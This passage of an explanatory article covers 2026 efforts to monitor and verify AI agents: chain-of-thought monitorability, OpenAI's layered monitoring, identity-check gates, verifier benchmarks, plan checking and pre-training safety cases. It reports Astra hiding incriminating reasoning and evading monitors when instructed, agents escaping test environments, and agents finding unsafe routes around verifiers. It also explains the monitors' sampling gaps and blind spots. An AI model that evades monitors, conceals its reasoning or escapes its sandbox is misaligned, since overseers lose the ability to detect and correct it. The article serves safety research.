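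In the same year, other researchers, several of them from OpenAI, argued that the chain of thought is a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026). One precaution is to hide the reasoning from the grader, but developers can expose it by accident. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community website, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had included the chain of thought in the reward, affecting several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI saw no clear signs that these models had become harder to monitor, and it asked three outside organizations to review its analysis.

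### Readability in late 2026

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. The more detailed system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

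Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. Earlier in the year, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought and took this as a reason to trust monitoring, but that reason no longer applies to Astra.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. The company says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests of this kind, and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags came from a monitor that reads the reasoning, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is less revealing. OpenAI concludes that developers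 need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

A change in network design may make this more urgent. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until the written text no longer showed how a model reached its decisions. They did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

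### How OpenAI monitors its agents

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the layered system that OpenAI presented in October 2026. Probes first screen the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to a reviewing model, which reads the recent reasoning and tool calls. If the reviewer also finds the activity suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared. An action that the probes miss therefore has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, and the probes must miss about 45 before the reviewer has a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Activity from OpenAI's largest training runs skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

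Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that agents left their test environments several times in 2026. It also reports that when OpenAI replayed the record of one incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew about the incident when they built the system, and replaying one incident can't show how many false alarms the system raises in normal use.

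In August, OpenAI's target was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of a problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Half an hour may be soon enough to stop a training run, but it is too late to stop a payment, so engineers need a check that runs before any single action with immediate consequences.

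### No payment before the identity check

Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds, and the shop's policy is that it must not pay anyone whose identity it hasn't confirmed. For each customer u, an engineer can write this as

¬pay(u) W confirmed(u).

The operator W, "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true. If the identity check never succeeds, the agent must never pay. This rule is a safety property, like the robot's rule against collisions.

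To enforce the rule, the engineer puts a small program, or gate, between the model and its tools. The gate stores one bit per customer, which is 0 at the start and changes to 1 only when the identity tool reports a match. Customer 417 now asks for a refund of $60:

| Event | Bit for customer 417 | Gate's response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls pay(417, 60) | 0 | blocks the call and returns "identity not confirmed" |
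| The agent asks for an email address and postcode | 0 | lets the message through |
| The agent calls the identity tool, which reports a match | changes to 1 | records the match |
| The agent calls pay(417, 60) again | 1 | lets the payment through |

Sah and colleagues saw the same sequence in an airline task. The agent tried to change a booking without an identity check, and a verifier rejected the call and gave the reason. The agent then apologized, asked for the customer's details and finished the task correctly.

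An engineer can prove that the gate works because it has only two states per customer. It releases a payment only when the customer's bit is 1, and the bit becomes 1 only after a match, so no sequence of calls can release a payment before a match. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds regardless of the model's size or how well it was trained.

The proof assumes that the gate checks every payment. If the agent can also issue gift cards and the engineer forgot to count these as payments, the gate will let them through. The proof also relies on the identity tool being right. In the John Doe case, the tool reported a match, so the bit would have changed to 1 and the agent would have obeyed the formula while breaking the shop's policy.

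Sah and colleagues propose to close this gap by tracing where each identifier came from. The gate would reject a name or customer number that had not appeared in an earlier tool result, and an engineer could extend the check to also accept details from the customer's messages. "John Doe" and 12345 would fail this check. They have not tested the idea, and a strict version would also reject some legitimate calls, such as when a customer spells out a number in words and the agent converts it to digits.

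### Blocked actions and finished tasks

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so researchers need a measure that counts safety and success together. Sah and colleagues define the safe success rate over n tasks as

SSR = (1/n) Σ rewardᵢ · (1 − violationᵢ),

where rewardᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke a rule at any point along the way. If an agent completes 25 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 21 of those, its SSR is 4%.

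Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, present one result from *The Verifier Tax* as among the most important in the field: a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They explain that the agents found other unsafe routes. The original study supports the two numbers but only part of this explanation, because the agents rarely succeeded safely without a verifier either:

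| Model and task | Success, no verifier | SSR, no verifier | Success, with verifier | SSR, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

So the verifier didn't turn safe successes into failures. In the third row, it seems to have made the agent somewhat safer but slightly less likely to complete tasks. Agents with a verifier used between 2 and 2.8 times as many tokens as those without one.

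The 94% is for one model in the shop tasks and is measured per proposed action, whereas the SSR is measured per task. If an agent proposes ten forbidden actions in a task and each has a 94% chance of being blocked, all ten are blocked only 54% of the time. The verifier and the researchers' audit probably didn't count the same violations either. The audit found that most of this model's violations were invented identifiers. The verifier, a language model that read each proposed call, may have missed some of these because an invented postcode looks much like a real one.

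After the verifier rejected three of the agent's proposals in a row, the system let the last one through, though this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. More than 95% of rejections were isolated, so the agent usually found another action that the verifier would accept, but it seldom went on to complete the task.

Both models are weak by the standards of 2026, and newer agents do much better on some tests. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which simulates aircraft emergencies and makes safety a condition of success, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of runs. Across the 12 models tested, 93% of the unsafe runs also failed the task. In *AgentS4D* (2026), where agents do office work and meet various risks along the way, most unsafe runs completed the task. The agents completed 94% of their tasks, but 71% of the completed runs were unsafe, so only about 27.5% of all runs were both complete and safe.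 Following the procedure is most of the task in a cockpit, whereas an office agent can read files it has no permission to open and still deliver a perfect report, so a grader that checks only the report will miss the violation.

Agents also act unsafely more often when no permitted route to the goal exists. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases that had a safe solution, but in 27% to 40% of cases where the right response was to refuse, ask or step in. A gate can create this situation by blocking the only call that would finish the task.

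### Checking a plan before the first step

A gate that checks one call at a time can leave a task half finished. Suppose the shop's agent cancels customer 417's order and then tries to pay the refund. The gate blocks the payment until the customer proves their identity, and if they can't, they have neither the goods nor the money.

Checking the whole plan in advance avoids this. The survey by Dantas and colleagues defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the question is whether π satisfies a safety property φ. To answer it, an engineer describes each tool by its preconditions, which must hold before the call, and its effects. PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, does this. Here, pay(417) requires confirmed(417), and a successful identity check makes confirmed(417) true. The checker then goes through the plan:

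1. cancel the order: allowed
2. pay the refund: precondition false, so the checker rejects the plan

The agent has not yet acted, so it can move the identity check to the front. If the new plan passes, the checker has proved that the plan obeys the rule, provided the tools behave as described.

Calls often don't go as planned, because a payment may fail or a customer may change their mind. With three possible results per call, a ten-step plan can unfold in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. The engineer can have the checker cover all of them, or have it stop the agent and check a new plan after each unexpected result. Neither method predicts which plan the model will write next. An engineer can prove that the gate enforces its rule and that a formalized plan obeys it, but no current tool can prove that a large language model will only propose safe plans.

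The translation into formal language is a weak point. On one benchmark covered by the survey, language models translated descriptions into PDDL with the correct meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. Such errors are easy to miss because the result usually looks valid. A model might translate the payment rule as

□(pay(u) ⇒ ◇confirmed(u)),

which says that every payment must eventually be followed by an identity check. A perfectly sound checker would then approve a plan that pays first and asks later. For a rule this short, an engineer can write the formula by hand. A company's full policy may contain hundreds of rules, and people would have to review each translation.

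Dantas and colleagues found no system that guarantees the safety of whole tasks, and they rank this among the most important open problems. They also rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low" because each depends on one or two studies. Runtime monitoring, the most mature approach in their survey, reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

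Developers also monitor the whole sequence of actions as it unfolds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. One cause was that the company's models remembered instructions less well as a task went on. OpenAI added a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user. It can detect a harmful pattern that no written rule covers, but unlike a plan check, it may do so only after some of the harm is done. It also can't provide a proof, because it has to judge what the agent is working towards.

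### A safety case before each training run

Gates and monitors also matter during training, when the agent's behaviour is least predictable. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for what developers should document before a frontier training run. Ideally, it wrote, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a kind of argument that aviation calls an assurance case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI would have developers make the argument before training, since a model can do damage before anyone deploys it.

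The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, hide the chain of thought from automated graders, and have their own models attack the test environment to find gaps. They should store records where no agent can alter them, and alerts should pause the run automatically. Senior staff, including the head of safety, must approve each run.

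OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but would still not be a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries that a list of known risks leaves out the unknown ones. He would also count an attempt to break a rule as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which OpenAI does not appear to do in its list. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and the next attempt may use a route that nobody has blocked.

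OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced by 18 November. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on capability limits, which developers could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards for each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. If applied strictly, this rule could hold back a more capable successor to Astra until developers could monitor it more reliably.

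OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower value. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI computed its published values on its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits it proposes.
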